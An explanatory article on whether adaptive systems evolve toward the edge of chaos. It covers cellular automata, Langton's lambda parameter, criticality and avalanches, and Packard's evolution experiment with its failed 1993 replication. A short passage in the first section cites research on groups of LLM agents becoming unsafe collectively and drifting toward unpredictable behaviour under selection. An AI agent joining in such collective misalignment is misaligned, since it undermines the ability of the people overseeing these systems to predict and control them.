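# Do adaptive systems evolve toward the edge of chaos, and is prediction hardest there?

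## Order, chaos and three claims about the boundary between them

The edge of chaos is the boundary, in a family of systems, between those that settle down and those in which small differences keep growing. Around 1990 several researchers proposed that systems at this boundary handle information better than systems on either side, and that natural selection tends to bring living things there. The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase in the late 1980s, according to the review *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (2022). Researchers have since applied the idea to cells, brains and, most recently, groups of AI agents.

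Much of the early work used cellular automata, which are simple enough to run by hand.

### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states. All the cells update together, in steps, by one fixed rule, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of nearby cells. The rule takes the form of a rule table, which lists the next state for every possible pattern of the neighbourhood. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, give a small example. The cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and a cell takes whichever state is more common among itself and its two neighbours:

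| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table has eight entries, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible tables. With three neighbours on each side instead of one, a table has 128 entries and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible tables. That is too many to check one by one, so researchers sample them.

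Suppose ten cells form a ring, with the last cell next to the first. The majority table then produces this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

The third cell starts as a 1 between two 0s (010), so the table gives 0. The fourth starts as a 0 between two 1s and becomes 1. After two steps the row consists of one block of each state and stops changing. If we then flip a cell in the middle of the block of 1s, the next step restores it. Flipping the cell at the end of the block makes the block permanently one cell shorter, but the change never spreads.

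Under a different table, small differences spread. A cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. If two copies of the ring start out differing in a single cell, they differ in two cells after one step and in four after three steps, scattered over a stretch of seven. On a longer row, the affected stretch keeps widening by one cell at each end per step until it spans the whole row.

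In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), the physicist Stephen Wolfram ran a large sample of rules from random starting rows and sorted the results into four classes. In class 1, nearly every start leads to the same uniform row. In class 2, the row settles into separate simple structures that stand still or repeat after a short time, as it does under the majority rule. Class 3 rules, including the one in the last paragraph, produce chaotic patterns. Class 4 rules produce complicated localized structures, some of them long-lived. Class 4 was rare. In one set of 32 rules, Wolfram put about half in class 3 and two in class 4.

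Wolfram gave no more exact test for membership of class 4, so the class has no rigorous definition, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. They add that a finite row has a finite number of configurations (1,024 for the ring of ten), so every rule, whatever its class, must eventually repeat itself. "Periodic" can therefore only mean that a finite row repeats much sooner than it has to.

Wolfram, in *History of cellular automaton classes*, names Packard, Christopher Langton and Wentian Li among those who, a little later, studied the idea that class 4 lies between class 2 and class 3. On this view, the four classes fall on a line from order to chaos. Langton arranged rules along such a line by lambda (λ), the fraction of rule-table entries that do not lead to a chosen "quiescent" state.

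### Chaos, critical states and avalanches

Even a completely deterministic system can be chaotic, meaning that two copies with almost the same starting point separate exponentially fast. If the initial difference is d₀, the difference after t steps is roughly d₀e^(Λt), where Λ is the growth rate, as long as the difference stays small. If differences double at every step, Λ is about 0.69, and a measurement error of one millionth grows to about 1 in twenty steps. A measurement a thousand times better extends the forecast by only ten steps. When Λ is negative, differences shrink, as when two marbles released at different points on the side of a bowl come to rest at the same place.

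The exponential formula does not carry over directly to a grid of cells, because a difference can spread no faster than the neighbourhood allows. Packard instead measured the speed at which the differing region spreads. Mitchell and colleagues describe this speed as analogous to the growth rate but not the same.

*Dynamical criticality* (Roli, Villani and colleagues, 2015) defines order, chaos and criticality by what happens to a small disturbance. On average, the disturbance dies out in an ordered system, spreads through the whole of a chaotic system, and stays about the same size for a long time in a critical system.

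The term "critical" comes from the physics of transitions. Iron can stay magnetized without an outside field only below 1,043 kelvin. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down. Exactly at the transition, patches of aligned atoms come in all sizes, while away from it they have a typical size. A critical state is the state exactly at a transition, where disturbances of every size occur. The edge of chaos is the case where order lies on one side of the transition and chaos on the other. A critical state need not lie at an edge of chaos, since magnetized and unmagnetized iron are not an ordered and a chaotic regime in the sense above.

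Sizes in a critical state typically follow a power law, which means that frequency falls as a fixed power of size. Earthquakes follow this pattern, unlike adult heights, which cluster so closely around an average that nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. *Fractal Dynamics of Earthquakes* (Bak and Chen, 1995) cites the long-established finding that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each added unit of magnitude. Each unit corresponds to roughly a hundredfold increase in energy, taking the middle of the range the paper gives, so earthquakes with a hundred times the energy are about a tenth as frequent. This ratio is the same for small and large earthquakes.

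An avalanche is the chain of changes that one small disturbance sets off. Bak and Chen illustrate it with falling sand, where each moving grain may stop, keep going, or dislodge two or more others. The branching ratio, σ, is the average number of further changes that one change directly causes. For example, if each person who hears a joke tells half a new person on average (σ = 0.5), the expected audience is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. For any σ below the critical value of 1, the expected audience is 1/(1 − σ), which is 10 at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1 the sum has no limit. Most jokes still stop spreading after a few tellings, because a chain can always end by chance, but a few continue for a very long time. In the simplest mathematical version, with no limit on the number of listeners, chains a hundred times as long are about ten times rarer, the same proportion as in the earthquakes.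 Above 1, a chain that survives its first few rounds grows explosively. At σ = 1.2, the expected number of new listeners in the twentieth round is 38.

The two measures can agree. Bak and Chen simulated a fault in the Earth's crust at its critical state, running pairs of nearly identical copies. The differences between copies grew as a power of time rather than exponentially, so Λ was zero. Bak and Chen placed the system "at the border of chaos".

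### Selection and drift

Selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their features, and leave more copies the better they do. Computer scientists imitate selection with genetic algorithms, programs that score candidate solutions, keep the better ones, and recombine and mutate them to make the next generation.

A population also changes when nothing selects for performance, through mutation, recombination and chance. This change is called drift, and it can have a direction. If 128 coins start as all heads and someone keeps turning over coins picked at random, about half will soon show tails. This happens because there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to have exactly 64 heads and only one way to have 128, not because an even split has any advantage. Rule tables with 128 entries, each 0 or 1, drift toward an even split in the same way. A population's arrival at some value is therefore good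 evidence of selection only if drift would have taken it somewhere else.

### The three claims

The computation claim is that systems at the boundary can best store, transmit and process information. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, started from the premise that any computer must hold information for as long as necessary, carry it over long distances, and let stored and moving information alter each other. In an ordered system, a change disappears before it travels far, while in a chaotic one, noise spreads and corrupts stored information. Langton compared the transition between order and chaos to that between a solid and a fluid, and suggested that life might have begun near such a transition.

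The strength of this claim depends on what counts as computing. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three meanings. A cellular automaton may carry out a useful task, such as processing an image. It may be able to imitate any programmable computer, given the right starting row. Or it may contain memory and signals that an observer can measure, whether or not they serve any purpose. A rule could be excellent by one of these standards and poor by another.

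The evolution claim is that selection moves adaptive systems to the boundary. Packard tested it by breeding cellular automaton rules. Stuart Kauffman, a biologist who modelled genes as switches that turn one another on and off, gave it its broadest form in *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"* (1991), as a "bold hypothesis" about complex adaptive systems in general, including bacteria, companies and nation states. One of his arguments is that both chaos and deep order hinder adaptation. In a chaotic system, almost any mutation changes behaviour drastically, so useful changes cannot build up. Deep in the ordered regime, a mutation changes so little that adaptation is too slow when the environment shifts. However, Kauffman placed real gene networks just inside the ordered regime rather than at the boundary itself.

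Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, applied the idea to coevolution, in which each species' success depends on what other adapting species do. If frogs evolve sticky tongues, for example, slippery feet become an advantage for flies. They proposed that selection could tune how strongly species affect one another until the ecosystem is only just stable, with avalanches of further adaptation of all sizes.

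The prediction claim is that a system's behaviour is hardest to predict at the boundary. An early source is Wolfram's 1984 paper. Wolfram conjectured that for class 3 automata, a simple algorithm may give a cell's later value once all the starting cells that affect it are known. The chaotic rule described earlier has such a shortcut. On a long enough row, a cell's state after 1,024 steps depends only on the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right, and it is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For class 4, Wolfram conjectured that there may be no quicker way to find a cell's later value than to run the automaton.

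But chaos itself makes prediction hard for a forecaster who cannot measure the starting state exactly. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, cite earlier work in which the complexity of predicting a chaotic system grows exponentially with time. Bak and Chen's model fault is an intermediate case. They judged it impossible to forecast a single earthquake, because its size depends on minor details far from where it starts, yet they thought the situation "less desperate" than in full chaos. The prediction claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the forecaster knows and wants to know.

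One of these claims can be true without the others. If survival takes difficult computation, and the boundary is the best place to compute, then selection ought to lead there. But the computation claim could also be true of a population whose members survive by doing something as simple as a thermostat's task. Selection would then favour order, and chaotic systems could still be the hardest to forecast. Or Kauffman could be right that populations end up at the boundary because improvements through mutation accumulate there, while the best computers lie deeper in the ordered regime and the systems that are hardest to forecast lie in the chaotic one.

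The prediction claim can also be true without the other two. For example, the size of the next avalanche is hard to predict only when σ is between the extremes. When σ is close to zero, the avalanche is nearly always tiny, and when σ is far above 1, it nearly always spreads through the whole system. This would still be true if systems in the middle range were useless for computing and if selection kept species well away from that range because large avalanches kill.

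Likewise, evidence against one claim may not count against another. Mitchell and colleagues failed to reproduce Packard's result and concluded that his experiment no longer supported either the computation claim or the evolution claim. But they wrote that computing ability might still be associated with the transition, and that adaptive systems might still move there to exploit that ability.

### From sandpiles to AI agents

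The physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), in *Self-organized criticality*, argued that large systems of interacting parts can reach a critical state through their own dynamics, without selection or anyone tuning a parameter. They illustrated this with a slowly growing sandpile. Scientific American's *Self-Organized Criticality* (1991) presented the idea to general readers as a possible explanation of earthquakes, markets and ecosystems. It matters for the evolution claim because a living system found at a critical state might have reached it without being selected for it.

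The same questions now come up about AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out tasks and interact with one another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) lists finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance as areas where groups of agents already work, and cites evidence that a group can be unsafe even when each agent is safe alone. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a continuously running environment in which dozens of agents have cooperated to create and maintain shared institutions. *World Model Science* (2026) draws directly on Bak and Langton, treating chains of errors in an agent's long task as avalanches.

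People who build and use such agents select among them by keeping the ones that perform well and dropping the rest. If the evolution claim and the prediction claim both held for these populations, ordinary competition could move them into the regime where their behaviour is hardest to predict, without anyone intending it.

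## Langton's survey of cellular automaton rules

Langton wanted to know where to look for rules that can compute, in a space far too large to search rule by rule. Lambda puts the rules in order by a simple count. With K possible states per cell and N cells in the neighbourhood, counting the cell itself, a rule table has K^N entries. If n of them lead to the quiescent state, then

λ = (K^N − n) / K^N

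The Game of Life, John Conway's two-state automaton on a square grid, has a λ of 0.273 if "dead" is the quiescent state. The neighbourhood is a cell and its eight neighbours, so the table has 2⁹, or 512, entries. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, which covers 56 entries. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, which covers another 84. In total, 140 of the 512 entries produce a live cell.

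At λ = 0, every entry in the rule table leads to the quiescent state. At λ = 1 − 1/K, all the states appear equally often, so the table is as mixed as possible. Langton worked mostly between these two values. He also required that a cell keep its state when its whole neighbourhood shares that state, and that rotating a neighbourhood not change the result.

Langton built rule tables in two ways. In the random-table method, he gave each entry a randomly chosen non-quiescent state with probability λ and the quiescent state otherwise. Each table was independent of the last, so this method sampled the rules at a given λ. In the table-walk-through method, he started with a table full of quiescent entries and replaced a few at a time, which let him follow one rule as λ rose and most of the table stayed the same at each step.

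### One dimension: how long a row takes to settle

The one-dimensional survey used four states and a five-cell neighbourhood, which gives 1,024 entries. Langton walked a table from λ = 0 to λ = 0.75 and ran it at each stage on a ring of 128 cells, starting from a random row. He recorded the length of the transient, the period before the row settles into its long-term behaviour:

| λ | Transient, in steps | Long-term behaviour |
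|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2 | uniform row |
| 0.20 | 7 to 10 | short repeating patterns |
| 0.40 | about 60 | patterns that repeat about every 40 steps |
| 0.45 | almost 1,000 | repeating patterns, some of which move |
| 0.50 | about 12,000 | repeating patterns |
| 0.65 | about 10 | chaos |
| 0.70 | 2 | chaos |
| 0.75 | 1 | chaos, close to random |

Chaotic rows never reach a final pattern, so for them Langton counted the steps until the share of occupied cells came within 1% of its long-run average. The upper and lower halves of the table therefore show slightly different quantities.

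Around the peak, even regular behaviour took a long time to recognise. At λ = 0.45, one structure seemed to repeat every 116 steps, but it moved three cells along the ring each time. It returned to its original position only after 128 of these cycles, or 14,848 steps.

Near the peak, at λ = 0.50, the length of the transient grew exponentially with the number of cells in the ring, but at low values of λ and at 0.75, the size of the ring did not affect its length.

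In a second set of runs, a patch of 20 cells started out random and the rest of the row was quiescent. Since a fully quiescent row never changes, the patch acts as a disturbance. The patch shrank below λ = 0.45 and grew above it. At 0.45 it did neither, which is how a disturbance behaves in a critical system.

Langton acknowledged that this walk was a tidy example. Other walks reached chaos at different values of λ. Often the behaviour jumped straight from fairly ordered to fairly disordered, without the long transients in between.

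### Two dimensions: entropy and mutual information

For a larger survey, Langton used eight states on a 64 × 64 grid, with a cross-shaped neighbourhood of five cells. Each rule table had 32,768 entries. He ran about 10,000 random tables and measured two quantities.

The first is entropy, which measures how varied a cell's states are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of time the cell spends in state i. Entropy is 0 bits for a cell that never changes and 3 bits for a cell that spends equal time in all eight states.

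The second is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one cell, A, reveals about the state of another, B:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Langton mainly compared a cell with itself one step later. If a fair coin toss sets the cell's state at each step, its entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0 because its present state doesn't help predict the next one. If the cell alternates between two states, its entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is also 1 bit because the present state determines the next. Both are 0 for a cell that never changes. Mutual information is therefore high only when cells vary in a pattern.

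Most rules had entropies either close to 0 or above 0.84 bits, with few in between. When Langton gradually raised λ for a single rule table, its entropy stayed near 0, jumped at some value of λ, and then climbed toward the maximum. The mutual information was close to 0 before the jump, rose suddenly at the jump, and then declined as the cells came to behave independently of one another.

Langton also plotted mutual information against entropy, leaving λ out. Mutual information peaked sharply at about a third of the maximum entropy. He explained the peak as a compromise, because a computer has to store information, which lowers entropy, and transmit it, which raises entropy. But mutual information can never exceed entropy, and the rules that reached this limit were all periodic. A cell that blinks on and off, for example, reaches the limit without computing anything of interest.

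### From long transients to computing

Langton argued that a computer needs lasting storage and long-distance signals, which require correlations between cells that are far apart in space and time. In his survey, correlations faded most slowly and transients were longest near the transition. He concluded that rules near the transition have the greatest potential for computing, and that class 4 rules belong there.

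He also found some of the parts of a computer. The rule at λ = 0.45 produced small moving structures. When one hit a stationary, repeating structure, another moving structure came out in the opposite direction. Mathematicians had already proved that the Game of Life can imitate any computer by using similar parts, with moving "gliders" as signals and "blinkers" as storage. According to Langton, Life's λ of 0.273 lies in the transition region for rules of its kind.

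Langton compared the long transients to the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Langton suggested that there may similarly be no general way to determine whether a row near the transition will eventually freeze. This is easy to determine away from the transition, where ordered rows soon freeze and chaotic rows do not. His suggestion is an early version of the prediction claim, but it covers only whether a row will freeze. Someone who knows that a row will stay chaotic still may not know the state of any particular cell.

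Langton described the whole interpretation as a conjecture. Its main gap is that he inferred computing ability from his measurements of transients, entropy and mutual information, and never measured it directly. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 1993 that no experiment had yet linked λ to an independent measure of computing.

Long transients are weak evidence that a rule can store and send messages, because chance can produce them without either ability. Langton observed that at λ = 0.50 the active area fluctuated widely, and that a large fluctuation eventually ended the activity. If activity stops only when every part of the row happens to become inactive at about the same time, the wait grows exponentially with the length of the row, for the same reason that ten coins take about a thousand throws to come up all heads and twenty coins take about a million.

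The Game of Life is better evidence because people have built a computer in it. Langton built a similar one in another two-dimensional automaton near the critical lambda. However, two examples cannot show that computation is more common near the transition than elsewhere, and Mitchell and colleagues report that Langton said these constructions do not establish a necessary connection between computation and the transition.

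Chaotic rules may also be able to compute. Mitchell and colleagues describe how James Hanson and James Crutchfield filtered out the chaotic background of some automata and found particles moving through it. The unfiltered patterns looked random, both to the eye and by the statistics Langton used. Martínez, Seck-Tuoh-Mora and Zenil (2012), in *Wolfram's Classification and Computation in Cellular Automata Classes III and IV*, argue that class 3 rules are capable of computation and that nothing in principle prevents them from imitating any computer.

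### Rules with the same λ

Even if computing ability did peak at the transition, λ would be useful only if it showed where the transition was. The smallest rule tables show how badly it can fail. Each of these four rules has two states and a three-cell neighbourhood, and each has λ = 1/2:

| Rule | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
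| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | soon freezes |
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never changes |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | chaotic |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | chaotic |

Under the copying rule, each cell keeps its state. Rule 30 is named under Wolfram's numbering, because its entries, read from right to left, form the number 30 in binary. Langton's surveys would have excluded rule 30 because it turns a cell in a block of 1s into a 0. The parity rule, which makes a cell 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1, meets both of his restrictions but is still chaotic.

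Langton's answer to this kind of example was that λ separates order from chaos well when K and N are large but poorly when they are small. He wrote that for two states and three cells λ is only roughly correlated with behaviour, so his own surveys used at least four states and five cells. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cellular Automata and Heterogeneous Topology Networks* (2024) also notes that the method does not seem to work for the smallest rules.

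But larger tables have the same problem. In *A New Parameter F to Classify Cellular Automata Rule Table Space*, Sakai and Kanno examined rules with four states and five cells, the family in Langton's one-dimensional survey. At λ = 0.44, random tables were periodic, chaotic or in between in similar proportions. They then took a chaotic table at λ = 0.6 and swapped entries. Each swap changed one entry so that it no longer broke up a stretch of three or four quiescent cells, and changed another in the opposite direction to keep λ fixed. After eleven swaps, the table had the very long transients that they took as the sign of the edge of chaos. After twelve, with 24 of its 1,024 entries changed and λ still at 0.6, it was periodic.

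Tables with the same λ can differ this much because λ gives every entry equal weight, while a running automaton uses some entries far more than others. On a mostly quiet grid, it constantly looks up the patterns that contain a single active cell. Langton and the physicist William Wootters calculated the effect for the eight-state rules of the two-dimensional survey in *Is There a Sharp Phase Transition for Deterministic Cellular Automata?*. Only 35 of the 32,768 patterns have exactly one active cell, and the rotation requirement leaves 14 independent choices among them. At λ = 1/2, half of these patterns should lead to the quiescent state on average, but the fraction has a standard deviation of 0.156 from table to table. One table may therefore commonly send a third of them to the quiescent state and another table two thirds. The standard deviation of λ is only 0.006. They found that differences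 of this kind were the main source of the spread in entropy among chaotic rules.

### Parameters meant to improve on λ

Sakai and Kanno used their swaps to define a second parameter, F, which counts the entries that break up quiescent stretches and gives more weight to those that break longer ones. At λ = 0.6, F can range from 0 to 11.8, and every change they recorded between periodic and chaotic behaviour fell between 1.5 and 4.5, about a quarter of that range. Rules well above this band were mostly chaotic and rules well below it mostly periodic, so F and λ together predict behaviour much better than λ alone. But they do not give a sharp boundary, and most rules inside the band are periodic or chaotic, not complex. Sakai and Kanno also found the band at every λ they tried from 0.2 to 0.8, so for these rules the edge of chaos spans most of the λ scale that was supposed to locate it.

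*A Survey of Cellular Automata* (2016) describes two other parameters. Andrew Wuensche's Z measures how easily one can work backwards from a row to the row before it, deducing one cell at a time. Z is 1 for rule 30 and parity but 1/2 for majority, so it distinguishes majority from the other two, which λ does not. But Z is also 1 for the copying rule, because each row's only possible predecessor is itself. Burton Voorhees's Θ measures how far a rule is from being additive, meaning that the effects of separate disturbances add up. Copying and parity are both additive, though copying is frozen and parity is chaotic.

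Another approach is to classify automata by their behaviour instead of their rule tables. In *Convolutional neural networks for automated cellular automaton classification*, Rollier, Daly and Baetens (2024) treat the pattern that a rule produces over time as a picture and have a computer sort the pictures into classes. This avoids the weaknesses of λ, but it requires running every rule first, and Langton had introduced λ to narrow down the rules worth running. *On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates* (2020) argues that λ can still do that. At very low λ nearly every rule is ordered, so a search for complex behaviour can skip those rules.

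### Where is the critical lambda?

In physics, a phase transition shows up as a marked change in quantities averaged over a whole system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that Langton's averages showed no such change at any particular λ. Individual walks did jump, but at different values of λ, so averaging them produced a gradual slope. When Langton aligned 50 walks at their jumps, the change looked sharp. However, he could locate the jumps only by running the automata, so the adjusted graph can't be used to predict behaviour from a table. For similar reasons, Olbrich (2008), in the lecture slides *Complex Systems Methods*, calls Langton's use of "phase transition" only metaphorical and notes that he offered no quantitative test of criticality.

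Wootters and Langton asked whether the jumps would line up by themselves if the tables were larger. Keeping the five-cell neighbourhood, they estimated that the spread in entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number of states, K, grows. Going from 8 states to 70 would reduce the spread only by a factor of three, so they went directly to the limit of infinitely many states. This limit can be simulated because no active state ever turns up twice. Every neighbourhood containing an active cell is therefore new, and its table entry amounts to a new random draw. The program only has to record whether each cell is active. A fully quiescent neighbourhood gives a quiescent cell, and any other gives an active cell with probability λ.

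In this limit the transition was sharp, at λc ≈ 0.27. The branching ratio, σ, roughly explains this value. An isolated active cell belongs to five neighbourhoods, each of which produces an active cell with probability λ, so σ is 5λ and reaches 1 at λ = 0.2. The actual critical value is higher because the neighbourhoods of nearby active cells overlap, and a neighbour activated by two cells counts only once. For larger neighbourhoods of N cells, the same reasoning suggests a critical value close to 1/N. Wootters and Langton expected it to move toward 0 as N grows, until no ordered region remains.

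This result is the best evidence that λ can mark a real transition, but it gives little support to the claim about computation. An automaton whose every active step amounts to a new coin toss is unlikely to support reliable memory and signals. The figure of 0.27 also does not apply to other rules. It is close to the Game of Life's 0.273, but Life has two states and a nine-cell neighbourhood.

Packard estimated the critical λ for two-state rules with a seven-cell neighbourhood. He sampled many rules at each λ and measured the average speed at which a small difference spread along the row. His curve, which Mitchell and colleagues reproduce, shows that the speed is zero at both ends of the scale and greatest in the middle. It rises gradually around λ = 0.23 and falls gradually around λ = 0.83. There are two critical values because Packard covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and a rule table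 full of 1s is as orderly as one full of 0s.

These values are rough. If we swap 0s and 1s throughout a rule, λ becomes 1 − λ and the behaviour is otherwise the same, so the two critical values should add up to 1, but Packard's add up to 1.06. In their other 1993 paper, Mitchell and colleagues read the values from the same curve as 0.25 and 0.80. They also cite a theoretical estimate of where differences begin to spread, which gives a lower value of 0.146.

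Rules with the same λ also had very different spreading speeds, which the curve does not show. A seven-cell rule devised by Peter Gacs, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin has λ = 1/2, in the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic, yet it reliably settles down. The tables for seven-cell rules like this one have only 128 entries, whereas Langton considered 1,024 a suitable minimum. Packard nevertheless used them, and the two critical values from the curve, to test whether selection leads to the edge of chaos.

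## Packard's evolution experiment and its failed replication

Packard's 1988 experiment tested the computation claim and the evolution claim together. He used a genetic algorithm to breed seven-cell rules for a task, then checked whether the resulting rules had λ near its two critical values. When Mitchell and colleagues re-examined his work, they called it the only published experiment to link λ directly with computing ability in cellular automata. They ran a similar experiment in 1993 and got a very different result.

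### The task

Packard's task was density classification, which means deciding whether a row of cells starts with more 1s than 0s. Every cell should end up with whichever value was more common at the start, and then keep it. An odd number of cells rules out ties.

No cell can do this by counting, because each holds a single 0 or 1 and, under a seven-cell rule, responds only to itself and three neighbours on each side. Information therefore moves at most three cells per step and takes at least 25 steps to reach the far side of a ring of 149 cells. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that anyone reading along the row would need to keep a running tally of the surplus of 1s, which takes more memory as the row gets longer. An automaton has to spread that memory over many cells.

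Under the majority rule, the obvious candidate, the row soon freezes into blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, as the ring of ten cells described at the start did. In *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996) measured a success rate of 0.000 for the seven-cell version on 10,000 random rows.

The Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule does much better. Under this rule, a 0 becomes a 1 only if the cells one and three places to its left are both 1s. A 1 becomes a 0 only if the cells one and three places to its right are both 0s. Here it classifies a ring of thirteen cells that starts with five 1s:

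| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

An alternating pattern appears where the 1s end and the 0s begin, and grows by one cell at each end per step. The other boundary, where the last cell of the ring meets the first, does not move. The alternating pattern therefore replaces the shorter block first, and the longer block spreads around the whole ring. In effect, the rule compares the lengths of two blocks that may be far apart. The simple majority rule would leave this starting row unchanged.

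Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin designed their automaton to store one bit reliably even if its cells sometimes made mistakes, not to classify rows. When their rule was used as a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues found that all its errors were on rows with close to equal numbers of 1s and 0s, where it was wrong about 30% of the time.

### Packard's genetic algorithm

The Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule gave Packard the idea of breeding rules for the same task. His program, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, worked like this:

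1. It represented each rule as a string of 128 digits, one for each entry in the rule table. The starting rules were random, but their values of λ covered the range from 0 to 1 evenly.
2. It ran each rule on a set of random rows, with proportions of 1s ranging evenly from 0 to 1. A rule's score on a row was the fraction of cells in the correct state at the end. For example, if a row should have become all 1s and finished with 90% 1s, the score was 0.9. The rule's fitness was its average score.
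3. It ranked the rules by fitness and removed some fraction from the bottom.
4. It replaced them with offspring of the remaining rules. To make these, it cut two strings at the same randomly chosen place, exchanged the pieces, and occasionally flipped a digit.
5. It returned to step 2 and continued for 100 generations.

A rule that makes the whole row blink between all 0s and all 1s can score well by luck if it is in the right phase when the run ends, so Packard averaged the score over several final steps. To keep the population varied, he also reduced the fitness of any new rule that was too similar to an existing one.

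After 100 generations, the rules had gathered around λ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.83, the two critical values that Packard had estimated from how fast differences spread. Each run gathered around only one of these values, so both peaks appear only when the runs are combined. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos when survival requires complex computation. His explanation, similar to Langton's, was that rules near the transition can communicate information selectively over space and time.

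The clusters were fairly loose. Packard's graph divides the λ scale into bins about 0.067 wide, and Mitchell and colleagues estimated that six of these bins, three around each critical value, held about 66% of the final rules. But those six bins cover 40% of the scale, so they already held about 40% of the evenly spread starting population.

### The 1993 experiment

Mitchell and colleagues also bred 128-digit rules. Each population had 100 rules, with starting values of λ spread evenly. They tested each rule on 300 random rows of 149 cells and drew new rows every generation. As in Packard's experiment, the proportion of 1s in the rows ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and a rule earned partial credit for each correct cell.

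Exactly half the test rows in each generation had a majority of 1s. This balance matters most at the start, when every rule has a fitness of about 0.5. If 51% of the rows had a majority of 1s, a rule with a table full of 1s would be right 51% of the time and one with a table full of 0s 49%. That difference could decide which half of the population survived, and the bias could last for many generations.

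Mitchell and colleagues ran each rule for about 320 steps, the longest that the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule had taken in their trials. They varied the exact number at random, which removed the advantage of blinking rules. The 50 fittest rules passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program bred 50 more, flipping an average of 3.8 digits in each. They ran the experiment 30 times, for 100 generations each time, which produced 3,000 final rules.

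| | Packard | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks | λ ≈ 0.23 and 0.83 | λ ≈ 0.43 and 0.57 |
| Rules in the six bins around the critical values | about 66% | 5 out of 3,000 |
| Range of λ with any rules | the whole scale | about 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Best fitness | unpublished | 0.95 |

The five exceptions all had λ ≈ 0.33, at the inner edge of one of the six bins. No rules fell at Packard's peaks. As in his experiment, each run settled at only one of the two peaks, 14 at the lower and 16 at the higher.

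The best rules in nearly every occupied bin had a fitness between 0.93 and 0.95. By the same measure, the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule has a fitness of 0.98, and its λ is exactly 1/2. Packard did not publish the fitness of his rules, but he told Mitchell and colleagues that none of them matched the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule either. The best rule known for this task was therefore about midway between the two critical values.

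### Why good classifiers have λ near 1/2

Mitchell and colleagues argued that this follows from the task's symmetry between 1s and 0s. Suppose a rule has λ below 1/2, so that more of its entries lead to 0 than to 1. On some rows with a majority of 1s, it will reduce the number of 1s, perhaps to less than half. When that happens, the automaton has no record of the original row, so if it classifies the new row correctly, it will turn it into all 0s, which is the wrong answer for the original. The same argument works in reverse for λ above 1/2.

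The problem grows as λ moves away from 1/2. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1994), in *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, note that λ is also the expected share of 1s after one step from a random row. On a ring of 149 cells, a rule with λ = 0.23 would leave about 34 1s after one step, whether the row had started with 74 or 75, so only the arrangement of those 34 could still show whether 1s had been the majority.

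This argument is informal, and it doesn't rule out fairly good rules with λ away from 1/2. One evolved rule had λ ≈ 0.38 and a fitness of about 0.93.

In *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata*, Capcarrère and Sipper (2001) proved that a perfect classifier must keep the number of 1s constant and have a λ of exactly 1/2. They allowed any final pattern from which one can effectively tell which state was in the majority, so the proof also covers classifiers that don't end with all 1s or all 0s.

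The number of 1s must stay constant. Suppose a rule adds one 1 to some short row. If we put many copies of that row side by side on a longer ring, the rule adds roughly one 1 per copy. We can fill the rest of the ring with 0s or 1s so that just under half the cells start as 1s, and the added 1s push the total above half. The automaton then gives the wrong answer, as before. A rule that removes 1s fails in the same way.

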